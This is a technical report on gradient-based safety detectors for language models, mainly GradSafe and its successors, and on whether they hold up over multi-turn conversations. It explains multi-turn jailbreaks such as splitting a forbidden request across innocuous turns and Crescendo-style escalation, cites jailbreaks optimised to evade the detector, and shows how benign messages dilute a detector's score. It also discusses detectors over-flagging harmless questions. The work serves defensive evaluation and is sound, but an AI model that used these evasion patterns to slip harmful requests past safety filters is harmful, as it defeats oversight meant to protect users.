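# Do gradient-based safety detectors built on single prompts work on conversations with many turns?

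## Background: detectors, conversations and the measures used

A gradient-based safety detector flags harmful-looking requests to a language model. It computes the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to change the odds of an agreeing reply, and compares that direction with the one produced by known harmful requests. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a detector of this kind and tested it on two collections of single prompts.

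Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered about a million real chatbot conversations in *WildChat*, about 41% of which had more than one exchange. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) commissioned experienced testers to extract harmful answers from defended models. About 92% of the successful attempts on their main benchmark took more than one turn. The testers could take as many turns as they liked, so this figure reflects what skilled attackers prefer, and some of those attempts might have succeeded in one message. Li and colleagues point out that developers had evaluated their defences mainly against single-turn attacks. In conversations, a detector validated on isolated messages could miss attacks whose parts look harmless, and it could also flag long conversations in which nothing is wrong.

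### Models, jailbreaks and gradients

A large language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes by choosing one token after another. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers set during training. Even a small current model has hundreds of millions of parameters, and most are "weights", which set the strength of the connections inside the network. A safety-aligned model has been trained further to decline harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines jailbreaking as writing prompts designed to bypass such safeguards and make the system produce harmful content.

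The loss measures how badly a model predicted some text. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that token, so the loss is 0.69 if the probability was one half and 4.61 if it was one in a hundred. Gradient-based detectors pair the incoming prompt with a compliance token, a fixed agreeing reply that is usually "Sure", then compute the loss on that reply and use its gradient rather than its size.

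A gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss changes when that parameter goes up a little. If a model had only two parameters and a prompt's gradient were (3, 4), raising the first parameter by 0.001 would raise the loss by about 0.003, and raising the second by the same amount would raise it by about 0.004. Developers use gradients in training to decide how to adjust the parameters, but a detector computes the gradient without changing them.

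To compare two gradients, the detector takes their cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of their entries divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (|a| |b|)

Suppose known unsafe prompts give an average gradient of (3, 4), which is used as the unsafe reference direction. A new prompt with gradient (8, 6) scores (24 + 24) / (5 × 10) = 0.96 because its gradient points in almost the same direction. A prompt with gradient (4, −3) scores (12 − 12) / (5 × 5) = 0, and one with (−3, −4) scores −1. The gradient's length does not affect the score, so (80, 60) also scores 0.96. In a real model the gradients have many entries, and GradSafe compares them only on the safety-critical parameters, which are the slices of the weights on which unsafe prompts give similar gradients and safe prompts do not.

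Computing a gradient means working backwards through the whole network from the loss to each parameter, which requires the model's weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama, but only the company that holds a closed model can compute its gradients. For this reason, Xie and colleagues could not try their method on OpenAI's GPT-4. A business that uses a closed model over the internet can still screen its users' prompts with the gradients of an open-weight model, but this measures the open-weight model's response rather than the closed model's.

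Xie and colleagues calibrated the basic form of GradSafe on single prompts without training a network, so "trained on single prompts" describes it only loosely. They used two unsafe and two safe prompts to find the safety-critical parameters and the reference direction, and set a fixed cut-off of 0.25 on the score. The variant GradSafe-Adapt does fit a logistic regression classifier to a larger labelled set, also made up of single prompts.

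### What a detector receives, and when it acts

A turn is usually one user message and the reply to it. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, write a conversation as a sequence of such pairs, (u₁, r₁), (u₂, r₂), .... In work on gradient-based detectors, a turn is usually a user message alone, so a "window of W turns" means the last W user messages joined into one text.

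The simplest method gives the detector only the latest user message. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) object in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* that this discards the context a multi-turn attack builds up. Full-history scoring joins all user messages and scores them once, which keeps the context but mixes the attack with every harmless message around it. Windows cover more than the latest message but less than the full history. A conversation contains several windows, so their scores must be combined. Sheta and colleagues use the highest score, a rule known as max pooling.

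Designers must also decide whether a detector should read the assistant's replies. *Defensive M2S* (2026), which presents a way to compress conversations for safety classifiers, discards them, arguing that hostile intent lies mainly in the user's messages and that replies mostly add length. That is plausible when attackers state what they want, but less so if they get the model to say it for them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, instead describes a classifier that judges each reply in the context of the conversation. Paid attackers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in it over 226,000 queries, compared with 13 over 695,000 for an earlier system that judged prompts and replies separately. That is about half as many per query, a rough ratio because the counts are small and the two systems guarded different models, but it favours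 reading both sides of the conversation.

Detectors also differ in when they act. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) distinguishes an input guard, which decides whether a request reaches the model, from an output guard, which checks the reply during or after generation. Some products do both, such as the guard described in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which has one component that labels the user's prompt and another that labels each token of the answer as it appears. GradSafe is an input guard, because it needs only the prompt and the fixed reply "Sure", without the model having to write anything. Sheta and colleagues defend acting this early because, once harmful text exists, someone may have seen, logged or copied it, and an assistant that operates other software may have done something irreversible.

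As Lenin and colleagues note, a model that over-complies can give a harmful reply to an innocuous request, and no score that depends on the prompt alone can detect this. Sheta and colleagues also leave out the *earlier* replies in a conversation, although these already exist when a new message arrives and a detector that runs before the model answers could use them.

### Attacks spread over several turns

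An attacker limited to one prompt has to put the whole request into it, perhaps in disguise, but with several turns an attacker can split it across messages. For example, a school's tutoring assistant might have rules that forbid it to write essays for students. A student asks for the main themes of a novel, then for an outline on one of them, then for a sample sentence to open each paragraph, then for two more sentences after each. The student's last message is "Join these up and smooth the transitions." None of these messages asks for an essay, and the last one looks like a routine editing request to anyone who has not read the rest. Most of the essay is in the assistant's replies, which a detector limited to user messages does not process.

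Mishra and colleagues define this pattern formally. A conversation shows accumulated risk if it breaks a policy as a whole, every turn scored alone stays below a threshold τ, and a score that takes the history into account crosses its own threshold. They list several ways this can happen, including splitting a forbidden request into acceptable pieces, rephrasing requests to weaken refusals, and letting the goal drift. Many multi-turn attacks fall outside this definition, however. For example, one tactic that Li and colleagues recorded is to ask for the harmful thing directly, and a single-prompt detector might catch such a message without seeing the rest of the conversation.

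The difficulty also arises with users who are not attackers. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look ordinary on their own but mean something else after earlier signs of distress.

Three sources of conversations recur in the research. One is Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), which Li and colleagues compiled from their testers' successful jailbreak attempts. It contains 537 conversations with 2,912 user prompts. The public version omits the models' replies, so anyone who tests a detector on it has only the user's side of each conversation.

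*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes Crescendo, an attack that starts with a general question and gradually escalates by referring back to the model's replies. The paper also presents an automated version, which lets researchers generate many such attacks.

Zhao and colleagues collected WildChat, a set of 1,039,785 conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Users received free access to the models in return for sharing their chats. The conversations average about 2.5 turns, and 3.7% have more than ten.

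Researchers use WildChat as a sample of benign traffic, but not all of it is benign. At least one of two automatic toxicity classifiers flagged 10.46% of user turns, though both agreed on only 3.73%, and some users had pasted in jailbreak prompts that were circulating online. A detector's flag on a WildChat conversation is therefore not always a false positive. The version used also matters. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analyses the enlarged WildChat-4.8M, which runs to July 2025, but excludes everything from September 2024 onwards because of huge spikes in activity that did not look like people conversing.

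### Measures of accuracy

A detector gives each input a score and flags any input that scores above a cut-off, called the threshold. The table shows ten invented inputs, four attacks and six benign, in order of score.

| Rank | Score | Input | Above 0.50? | Share of attacks down to this rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | attack | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.85 | attack | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.71 | benign | yes | |
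| 4 | 0.64 | attack | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.55 | benign | yes | |
| 6 | 0.47 | attack | no | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| 7 | 0.43 | benign | no | |
| 8 | 0.38 | benign | no | |
| 9 | 0.34 | benign | no | |
| 10 | 0.30 | benign | no | |

At a threshold of 0.50, the detector flags five inputs, three of which are attacks. The true positive rate (TPR), the share of attacks it flags, is 3/4, or 75%. The false positive rate (FPR), the share of benign inputs it flags, is 2/6, or 33%. Precision, the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, is 3/5, or 60%. Many papers also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, which is 0.67 here. "Best F1" is the highest F1 that any threshold gives, here 0.80 with the threshold just below 0.47.

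ROC-AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores above a randomly chosen benign input. Four attacks and six benign inputs make 24 pairs. The two highest attacks score above all six benign inputs, the attack at 0.64 scores above five, and the one at 0.47 scores above four. The attack therefore scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, which gives a ROC-AUC of 0.875. A detector that ranks at random gets 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that attacks tend to score lower than benign inputs. ROC-AUC is named for the area under the "receiver operating characteristic" curve, which plots TPR against FPR as the threshold falls.

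Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each attack in the ranking: (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.67) / 4 = 0.85. Sheta and colleagues compute it this way, and Xie and colleagues report a closely related measure, the area under the precision-recall curve. Unlike ROC-AUC, average precision depends on the mix of attacks and benign inputs. If the table contained ten copies of every benign input, ROC-AUC, TPR and FPR would not change, but precision at the 0.50 threshold would drop to 3/23, or 13%, and average precision to 0.60. A random ranking has an average precision of about the share of attacks in the data, which is 0.21 in the main comparison by Sheta and colleagues, with 537 attacks and 2,000 benign conversations. Average precision values from datasets with different mixes are therefore not comparable.

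A detector can rank inputs well and still have a useless threshold. Suppose the developer had chosen a threshold of 0.20 on another dataset of short, plain questions, where no benign input scored above 0.15 and 0.20 seemed to leave a safe margin. Applying that threshold unchanged to the ten inputs above is an example of threshold transfer. Every input scores over 0.20, so the detector flags all ten, giving a TPR of 100%, an FPR of 100% and a precision of 40%, the share of attacks in the set. ROC-AUC is still 0.875. Even if all four attacks outranked all six benign inputs, which would raise ROC-AUC to 1, the detector would still block every legitimate user at this threshold.

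The FPR a service can tolerate depends on its traffic. Sheta and colleagues report the TPR at an FPR of 10%, which is convenient for comparing methods, but at that rate a service with a million benign conversations a day would flag 100,000 of them. Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers' thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and their final system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's production traffic. Those two figures are shares of all traffic, including attacks, so they approximate an FPR only because the attacks these classifiers screen for are rare.

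## How gradient detectors score a prompt, and their record on single prompts

GradSafe is first calibrated once for each model to find a list of safety-critical parameters and the unsafe reference direction on them. It then scores each incoming prompt using one backward pass through the model. Xie and colleagues built and tested the method on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta with about seven billion parameters.

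### Calibration from four prompts

The two safe reference prompts ask for a cake recipe and a story about pets. One unsafe prompt asks for fake news about China. The other, adapted from a jailbreak on a public website, tells the model to give its usual answer and then a second one without any ethics, and ends by requesting a pornographic story. Xie and colleagues place each prompt after a one-line instruction to be helpful, add "Sure" as the reply, and compute the gradient of the loss on that reply with respect to every parameter.

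Xie and colleagues expect this gradient to reveal unsafe prompts because of the model's safety training. After a harmful request, a safety-trained model gives "Sure" a low probability, and the gradient shows which parameter changes would raise it. They conjecture that those changes undo the safety training, so they should affect mostly the same parameters whether the request concerns fake news or pornography. After a request for a cake recipe, safety training does not suppress "Sure", so the gradient should look different.

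A model's weights are stored in matrices, or tables of numbers, and the gradient has the same layout. Xie and colleagues split every gradient matrix into rows and, separately, into columns, with each row or column counting as one slice. Llama 2 has 1,359,872 rows and 1,138,688 columns, for a total of 2,498,560 slices.

They then filter the slices. For each one, they average the gradients of the two unsafe prompts to get a reference slice, then take the cosine similarity between that reference and each of the four prompts' gradients for the slice. The gap is the mean similarity of the unsafe prompts minus that of the safe prompts. Slices with a gap above 1 count as safety-critical. The table applies the rule to four invented slices.

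| Slice | Mean similarity, unsafe prompts | Mean similarity, safe prompts | Gap | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | no |
| B | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 | no |
| C | 0.85 | −0.35 | 1.20 | yes |
| D | 0.80 | −0.50 | 1.30 | yes |

Slice A reacts to all four prompts in the same way, so it doesn't help tell them apart. The filter also rejects Slice B, even though the unsafe prompts agree there and the safe ones have nothing in common with them. Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so the gap can exceed 1 only if the safe prompts have a negative average similarity. The safety-critical slices are therefore the ones where the gradients for the cake and pet prompts point away from those for the unsafe prompts. In Llama 2, 11.78% of rows and 3.53% of columns pass, or about 200,000 slices. A threshold of 0.5 would have let through 56% of rows and 73% of columns.

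The filter compares each unsafe prompt with an average that already includes it, which makes the test easier for unsafe prompts to pass than it looks. Two gradients of equal length at right angles have a similarity of 0 with each other, but each has a similarity of 0.71 with their average. With millions of slices and only four prompts, some slices probably pass for reasons other than harmfulness. For instance, both unsafe prompts ask for a piece of writing, while only one of the safe prompts does.

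### Scoring a new prompt

GradSafe compares a new prompt's gradient with the stored reference separately on each safety-critical slice. The score is the plain average of these similarities, and GradSafe flags the prompt if it exceeds 0.25. If a model had only the four slices in the table, GradSafe would use C and D. A prompt with similarities of 0.50 on C and 0.10 on D would score 0.30, so GradSafe would flag it.

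Each slice counts equally in this average. If the model already assigns a high probability to "Sure" after a prompt, the gradient is small, but the prompt can still score high if the gradient points in the right direction.

GradSafe-Adapt uses logistic regression, which replaces the plain average with a weighted sum and turns that sum into a probability. Labelled training prompts determine the weight of each slice, so the detector can be fitted to one service's traffic. Xie and colleagues compared it with Llama Guard, a version of Llama 2 that Meta fine-tuned to classify prompts and replies. When trained on a fifth of the available prompts, GradSafe-Adapt did about as well as Llama Guard after further training on all of them.

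### Results on ToxicChat and XSTest

Xie and colleagues used two benchmarks that most later work on gradient-based detectors has also used. ToxicChat contains about 10,000 prompts that people typed into a public chatbot demonstration, labeled for toxicity. Its test half has 366 toxic prompts and 4,717 non-toxic ones. XSTest, which is designed to expose exaggerated caution, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Its safe prompts, such as a question about how to whittle a knife, resemble unsafe ones.

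GradSafe's area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) was 0.755 on ToxicChat and 0.936 on XSTest. The two figures are not comparable, because a random ranking would get about 0.07 on ToxicChat and 0.44 on XSTest. On both sets, GradSafe had a higher AUPRC than the other score-producing systems that Xie and colleagues tested in early 2024, including Llama Guard (0.635 and 0.889) and OpenAI's moderation service (0.604 and 0.779). GPT-4, which gives a verdict rather than a score, had a lower F1 than GradSafe on ToxicChat (0.604 against 0.707) and a slightly higher one on XSTest (0.921 against 0.900).

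At the 0.25 threshold, GradSafe caught 66.7% of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat with a precision of 75.3%, and 95.0% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest with a precision of 85.6%. Xie and colleagues do not report false positive rates, but we can calculate them from the figures they do report. On XSTest, GradSafe correctly flagged 190 of the 200 unsafe prompts. A precision of 85.6% then implies 222 flags in total, so it wrongly flagged 32 of the 250 safe prompts, or 12.8%. The same calculation for ToxicChat gives about 80 wrong flags among 4,717 prompts, or 1.7%. The false positive rate was more than seven times as high on XSTest, the set with alarming words, even though the threshold was the same and every input was a single prompt.

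The gradients contained information missing from the model's own answers. When Xie and colleagues asked Llama 2 whether each XSTest prompt was safe, it identified 99% of the unsafe prompts, but its precision of 50.9% means it also flagged about 76% of the safe ones as unsafe.

### What the score depends on

If GradSafe detects a conflict with safety training, it should fail on a model that has had none. Xie and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 before its safety training. GradSafe's AUPRC on XSTest was 0.574, not far above the 0.44 of a random ranking. This supports their explanation, but it also means the detector's accuracy depends on how the developer trained the model.

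The choice of reply also affects detection. With "I'm Sorry" in place of "Sure", AUPRC on XSTest was still 0.914, which makes sense if an explicit refusal engages the same parameters as an explicit agreement. AUPRC fell to 0.687 with the single token "I", which can begin either kind of answer. The signal therefore depends on the model having to take a clear position on the request.

Choosing the right slices of the gradient also improves detection. When Xie and colleagues skipped this step and took a single cosine similarity over the whole gradient, AUPRC on ToxicChat fell from 0.755 to 0.633. GradSafe-Adapt, which can learn to ignore useless parts of the gradient, fell less, from 0.816 to 0.731.

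Xie and colleagues tested how much the choice of reference prompts matters by writing ten unsafe prompts and drawing two at random, ten times. The mean AUPRC on XSTest was 0.911, with a standard deviation of 0.042. With five unsafe prompts it was 0.928, with a standard deviation of 0.022, and with all ten it was 0.932. Changing the safe prompts made almost no difference. The default pair scored 0.936, somewhat better than a typical random pair, and an unlucky choice could lose much of GradSafe's lead over Llama Guard. These tests measure only how well GradSafe ranks prompts. A new reference also shifts every score, so the tests don't show whether 0.25 would remain a sensible threshold.

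### GradCoo: removing the sign

Yang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models*, object to cosine similarity because it depends on sign. Two exactly opposite gradients get the lowest possible score, although both put the same relative weight on the same parameters. Yang and colleagues regard this as a bias that makes GradSafe overlook related prompts.

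Their detector, GradCoo, uses the same four reference prompts and the same reply. It groups the gradient by model component, such as an attention head (a part that relates words to one another), divides each group by its standard deviation, and takes absolute values. It also stores a safe reference alongside the unsafe one. For each component, it multiplies the new prompt's gradient entry by entry with each reference and adds up the products, which gives an unsafe sum sᵤ and a safe sum sₛ. The component's score is

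s = sᵤ / (sᵤ + sₛ)

A component with sums of 6 and 4 scores 0.6. A score of 0.5 means the prompt matches both references equally. GradCoo averages the scores over all components and compares the result with a threshold.

Using the same Llama 2 model, GradCoo had a higher AUPRC than GradSafe on both ToxicChat (0.789 vs. 0.755) and XSTest (0.955 vs. 0.936). At its chosen threshold on ToxicChat, GradCoo caught 77.9% of the toxic prompts, compared with GradSafe's 66.7%, but its precision was lower, at 71.4%. It was also less sensitive to the choice of reference prompts, with a standard deviation below one percentage point.

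Yang and colleagues also tested GradCoo on XSTest without the absolute values, and AUPRC fell to 0.575. The drop is more likely to come from GradCoo's formula, which needs positive inputs, than from directional bias. If sᵤ and sₛ can be negative, they can cancel in the denominator and make the ratio meaningless. Yang and colleagues take the drop as evidence that directional bias is a serious problem, but GradSafe keeps the signs and reaches an AUPRC of 0.936 on the same prompts.

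GradCoo's success also makes it less clear why GradSafe works. GradSafe uses only the slices on which safe and unsafe prompts have opposite signs, whereas GradCoo discards the signs and does slightly better. Both detectors separate the safe and unsafe prompts in these two benchmarks, but their scores do not establish that they do so by detecting a fixed "unsafe direction" in the model.

### SafeQuant: a trained classifier on gradient patterns

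*SafeQuant* (Padakandla, Babar and colleagues, 2025) discards even more of the gradient. It computes the gradient for the reply "Sure" in the model's last five transformer blocks, the stacked units that process text in sequence. For each neuron, it marks the 200 input connections with the largest absolute gradients as 1 and all others as 0. The result is a large grid that records where the gradient is strong but not its size or sign. The method divides this grid into 16 vertical strips and uses K-means, a standard method for sorting data into clusters, to summarise each strip by 20 typical patterns. The patterns go into a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between safe and unsafe examples.

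SafeQuant needs labelled training prompts, so it is closer to GradSafe-Adapt than to the basic GradSafe, although it has no reference direction. Its F1 was higher than GradSafe's on ToxicChat (0.85 against 0.71) but lower on XSTest (0.85 against 0.90).

The detectors differed more on disguised requests. Padakandla and colleagues tested them on prompts from WildJailbreak meant to persuade the model, and on 1,200 "WordGame" prompts of their own, which hide the key words of a request in a puzzle. Half of the WordGame prompts are harmless puzzles of the same form. With Llama 3 as the underlying model, GradSafe's F1 fell to 0.45 on WildJailbreak and 0.23 on WordGame, where it caught only 14% of the harmful prompts. SafeQuant's F1 was 0.85 on WildJailbreak and 0.80 on WordGame.

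The comparison favors SafeQuant, which trained on 80% of each set, while GradSafe used four unrelated prompts. Padakandla and colleagues also held out one topic at a time, such as malware, and still got 86% to 97% accuracy on WordGame, but the held-out prompts used the same puzzle format as the training prompts. The comparison still shows that a reference direction built from plain requests can miss disguised ones, even within a single message.

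Their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 academic subjects, also indicate how often the detectors flag harmless questions. Llama 3 answered 54.11% of the questions correctly without a detector, 42.60% with GradSafe, and 54.10% with SafeQuant. GradSafe does not alter the model, so the drop must come from questions it blocked. If it was equally likely to block questions the model could and could not answer, it blocked about a fifth of the exam.

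### Gradient Cuff: how easily a refusal changes

*Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) uses a different kind of gradient. It doesn't pair the prompt with a fixed reply or store a reference, so it doesn't meet this report's strict definition of a gradient-based detector, although researchers often compare it with GradSafe. It relies on the observation that a model may refuse a harmful prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next, because the model generates words partly at random.

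Hu and colleagues define the refusal loss of a prompt as the probability that the model does *not* refuse it. They estimate it by sampling ten replies and searching them for stock refusal phrases. If seven of the ten are refusals, the estimate is 0.3. Gradient Cuff rejects any prompt with an estimate below 0.5, meaning that more than half of the sampled replies were refusals.

If a prompt passes, Gradient Cuff then checks how sharply the refusal loss changes when the input changes slightly. It adds a small random shift to the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its words inside the model, and samples ten more replies. It does this for ten random shifts and combines the changes in refusal loss into an estimated gradient. If the gradient's length exceeds a threshold, Gradient Cuff rejects the prompt as a jailbreak. Hu and colleagues found that the refusal loss tends to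 be steeper around malicious prompts. The whole procedure can take 110 sampled replies for one prompt, while GradSafe uses a single backward pass.

Hu and colleagues set the detector's threshold using only harmless queries, choosing a cut-off that would reject at most 5% of a validation set. They then tested the detector on 100 other harmless queries and on six kinds of jailbreak. Averaged over the six kinds, it caught 88.3% of attacks on Llama 2 at an FPR of 2.2%, and 74.3% on Vicuna, another open-weight model, at an FPR of 3.4%. Without the gradient step, it caught 69.8% on Llama 2 and 29.6% on Vicuna.

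Hu and colleagues took the harmless queries from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models, and removed any that were toxic, incomplete, very short or not instructions. This filtering probably lowered the FPR. In the MMLU test by Padakandla and colleagues, Gradient Cuff lowered Llama 3's accuracy from 54.11% to 34.98%, a larger drop than GradSafe caused.

### Gradient-Controlled Decoding and the claim of fewer false positives

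*Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, 2026) adds a second reply to GradSafe. Its detector computes one score with "Sure" and another with "Sorry", and flags a prompt only if both exceed their thresholds. It uses 20 reference prompts, ten safe and ten unsafe, which Xie and colleagues wrote for their test of reference prompts. When it flags a prompt, it also forces the model to begin its answer with a refusal. On the three models timed, this delayed the first word of the answer by 13 to 18 milliseconds.

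Chiniya and colleagues state that their method cuts false positives by 52% relative to GradSafe at comparable recall on ToxicChat, XSTest and AdvBench. AdvBench contains 520 attacks and no benign prompts, so no detector can produce a false positive on it, and the claimed reduction can only come from ToxicChat and XSTest.

For XSTest, they report false positive rates of 7.11% for GradSafe and 3.33% for their own method. The precision and recall in the same table correspond to 32 and 15 wrongly flagged prompts, so the reported rates are shares of all 450 prompts, including the 200 unsafe ones. As shares of the 250 safe prompts, which is the correct denominator, the rates are 12.8% and 6.0%. Both are 1.8 times the reported figures, so the ratio between the detectors is unchanged. Their method wrongly flagged about half as many prompts as GradSafe, but its recall was 91% rather than 95%, so it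 missed 18 unsafe prompts instead of 10.

Gradient-Controlled Decoding produced about half as many false positives as GradSafe on XSTest, but more on ToxicChat, where it wrongly flagged 129 of the 4,717 safe prompts (2.7%) and GradSafe flagged 79 (1.7%). The reported rates of 2.54% and 1.55% are again shares of all prompts. Over the two benchmarks together, Gradient-Controlled Decoding wrongly flagged 144 prompts, 30% more than GradSafe's 111.

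The table gives the recomputed rates, with GradCoo for comparison.

| Benchmark | Detector | Precision | TPR | Safe prompts flagged | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | GradSafe | 75.5% | 66.4% | 79 of 4,717 | 1.7% |
| ToxicChat | GradCoo | 71.4% | 77.9% | 114 of 4,717 | 2.4% |
| ToxicChat | Gradient-Controlled Decoding | 67.3% | 72.7% | 129 of 4,717 | 2.7% |
| XSTest | GradSafe | 85.6% | 95.0% | 32 of 250 | 12.8% |
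| XSTest | GradCoo | 88.9% | 92.5% | 23 of 250 | 9.2% |
| XSTest | Gradient-Controlled Decoding | 92.4% | 91.0% | 15 of 250 | 6.0% |

On ToxicChat, GradCoo caught more attacks than Gradient-Controlled Decoding with fewer false positives. Chiniya and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

The second reply cannot explain all of these changes. Requiring two scores to pass instead of one can only remove flags, so the extra flags on ToxicChat, both correct and incorrect, must come from something else, such as the larger set of reference prompts, a different choice of slices or different thresholds. Chiniya and colleagues give two accounts of how they chose the thresholds. In one passage they maximise F1 on the 20 reference prompts, and in another they pick the best values from curves for ToxicChat and XSTest, the test sets. If they tuned the thresholds on the test sets, their method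 had an advantage over GradSafe, which used a fixed threshold of 0.25.

Both detectors still wrongly flagged questions about how to get hold of scissors, shoot a bow and arrow, and ask a roommate to move out without hurting their feelings. Chiniya and colleagues suggest adding such questions to the safe reference prompts. That may not help much, because the safe prompts had little effect on GradSafe's ranking in the tests by Xie and colleagues.

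Chiniya and colleagues say it is an open question whether their method works on conversations with several turns. The question was open for all the detectors described here until Sheta and colleagues applied GradSafe to conversations later in 2026.

### Independent tests on more attacks and models

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), who did not design GradSafe, later tested it on a wider range of jailbreaks in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. They disguised 417 harmful requests with different attack methods. On Llama 2, GradSafe caught nearly all the prompts from one method and none from another. Its success with a given method also varied from model to model.

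Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled retest in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. They had an interest in the outcome because they were presenting their own detector, but they set all detectors' thresholds by the same rule. They chose each threshold so that the detector flagged 5% of 200 ordinary benign prompts from Dolly, a collection of human-written instructions. The test set had 500 benign prompts and 500 jailbreaks made with GCG, an attack that appends a computer-optimised string of characters to a harmful request.

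GradSafe caught 71% of the jailbreaks and flagged 4% of ordinary benign prompts. Zhang and colleagues then replaced the benign half of the test set with prompts from OR-Bench, which contain alarming words but no harmful intent, like a question about baking a bomb-shaped cake. At the same threshold, GradSafe flagged 9% of them. Gradient Cuff caught 90% of the jailbreaks and flagged 5% of the ordinary prompts and 12% of the OR-Bench prompts.

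These figures probably underestimate how often the detectors flag alarming but harmless prompts. Zhang and colleagues used only OR-Bench prompts that the model would answer, arguing that a detector based on the model's internals could not be expected to clear a prompt the model treats as harmful. This is a reasonable way to compare detectors, but it leaves out the harmless prompts most likely to be flagged. They also tried adding alarming but harmless prompts to the examples GradSafe learns from. The share of such prompts it flagged fell from 9% to 8%, while its detection of jailbreaks fell from 71% to 67%.

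In a broader comparison, Zhang and colleagues tested ten kinds of attack on four models, with benign prompts from ToxicChat and OR-Bench. GradSafe's mean ROC-AUC was 0.813 on Llama 2, 0.632 on Llama 3, 0.473 on Mistral and 0.380 on Vicuna. The values below 0.5 mean that jailbreaks tended to score lower than benign prompts on Mistral and Vicuna. Even on Llama 2, the results ranged from 0.979 for AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak prompts automatically, to 0.252 for prompts that use persuasion techniques.

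The low figure for Vicuna fits the idea that GradSafe depends on safety training, since Vicuna's developers made it by fine-tuning Llama 2 on 70,000 conversations that users had shared. The Llama 3 figure is harder to explain this way, because Meta gave that model safety training too. What GradSafe detects in Llama 2 does not necessarily carry over to another aligned model, even one from the same company. Sheta and colleagues had a similar problem when they moved from Llama to Qwen for their tests on conversations.

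All these attacks were designed to defeat the model, not the detector. When Zhang and colleagues optimised jailbreaks to evade GradSafe as well, its detection rate fell sharply.

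## What the mathematics predicts when unsafe intent is spread over turns

When a developer joins several messages and scores them together, the added messages can raise or lower the GradSafe score, depending on what they add to the gradient.

### Why earlier messages affect the score

A language model uses the same weight matrices at every token position. At position i, a matrix W receives an input vector xᵢ and produces an output. The backward pass from the loss on "Sure" yields a second vector, δᵢ, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change in that output. The gradient of the matrix is a sum over all n positions:

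∂L/∂W = x₁ᵀδ₁ + x₂ᵀδ₂ + ... + xₙᵀδₙ

*Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) derives this sum for the feed-forward layers and shows that it also holds for a single neuron's slice of the matrix, the kind of unit GradSafe compares. *GradMetaNet* (2025) gives the same form for the attention matrices.

The detector computes the loss only on the reply, but its gradient sums contributions from positions across the whole text. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) uses the chain rule to show that the loss at a later position has a gradient through the weights as the model used them at each earlier position. A message from six turns ago therefore contributes to the gradient if it influences the probability of "Sure" at all. The exception is the last feed-forward layer, where only the final position contributes, although its input already carries information from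 earlier messages.

Grouping the terms by message gives one vector per message, and the detector compares the sum of these vectors with the unsafe reference direction. The three cases below use a simplified model in which each message's vector is fixed and has a simple length and direction, so they don't prove how real networks behave.

### Case 1: one message carries the signal

Suppose an attacker's last message contains the whole unsafe request and contributes a vector of length 1 along the reference direction. The k messages before it are benign. Each contributes a vector of length 1, at right angles to the reference and to the other benign vectors. The total still has a component of 1 along the reference, but its length has grown to √(1 + k), so the score is

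cos = 1 / √(1 + k)

The score is 0.71 with one benign message, 0.58 with two and 0.38 with six. A real unsafe message would score below 1 on its own, but its score would fall by the same factor, provided the rest of its gradient is also at right angles to the benign vectors. A message that scores 0.50 alone would drop to 0.25 after three benign messages, and GradSafe would no longer flag it at its usual cut-off. Sheta and colleagues call this effect gradient dilution.

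The position of the unsafe message also matters. Sheta and colleagues use windows that end at each user message, so the first window contains only the first message. If that message is the unsafe request, its score in that window is undiluted, and max pooling keeps the score however wide the later windows are. Full-history scoring does not protect an early request from being diluted by later messages.

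If dilution is the main effect, single-message windows should separate attacks from benign conversations best, and accuracy should fall as windows widen, especially when an attack's unsafe message comes late. Sheta and colleagues did find that accuracy was lower with wider windows on human-written attacks with Llama 3.1.

### Case 2: every message carries a little

Now suppose each of m messages leans slightly towards the reference. Each contributes a component a along it, plus noise of length 1 at right angles to the reference and to the other messages' noise. The aligned parts add up to m·a. The noise parts point in different directions, so their sum has a length of only √m. The score is

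cos = a√m / √(1 + m·a²)

The table compares the two cases, with a = 0.3 for the weak signal.

| Messages scored together | One unsafe message, the rest benign | Weak signal in every message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
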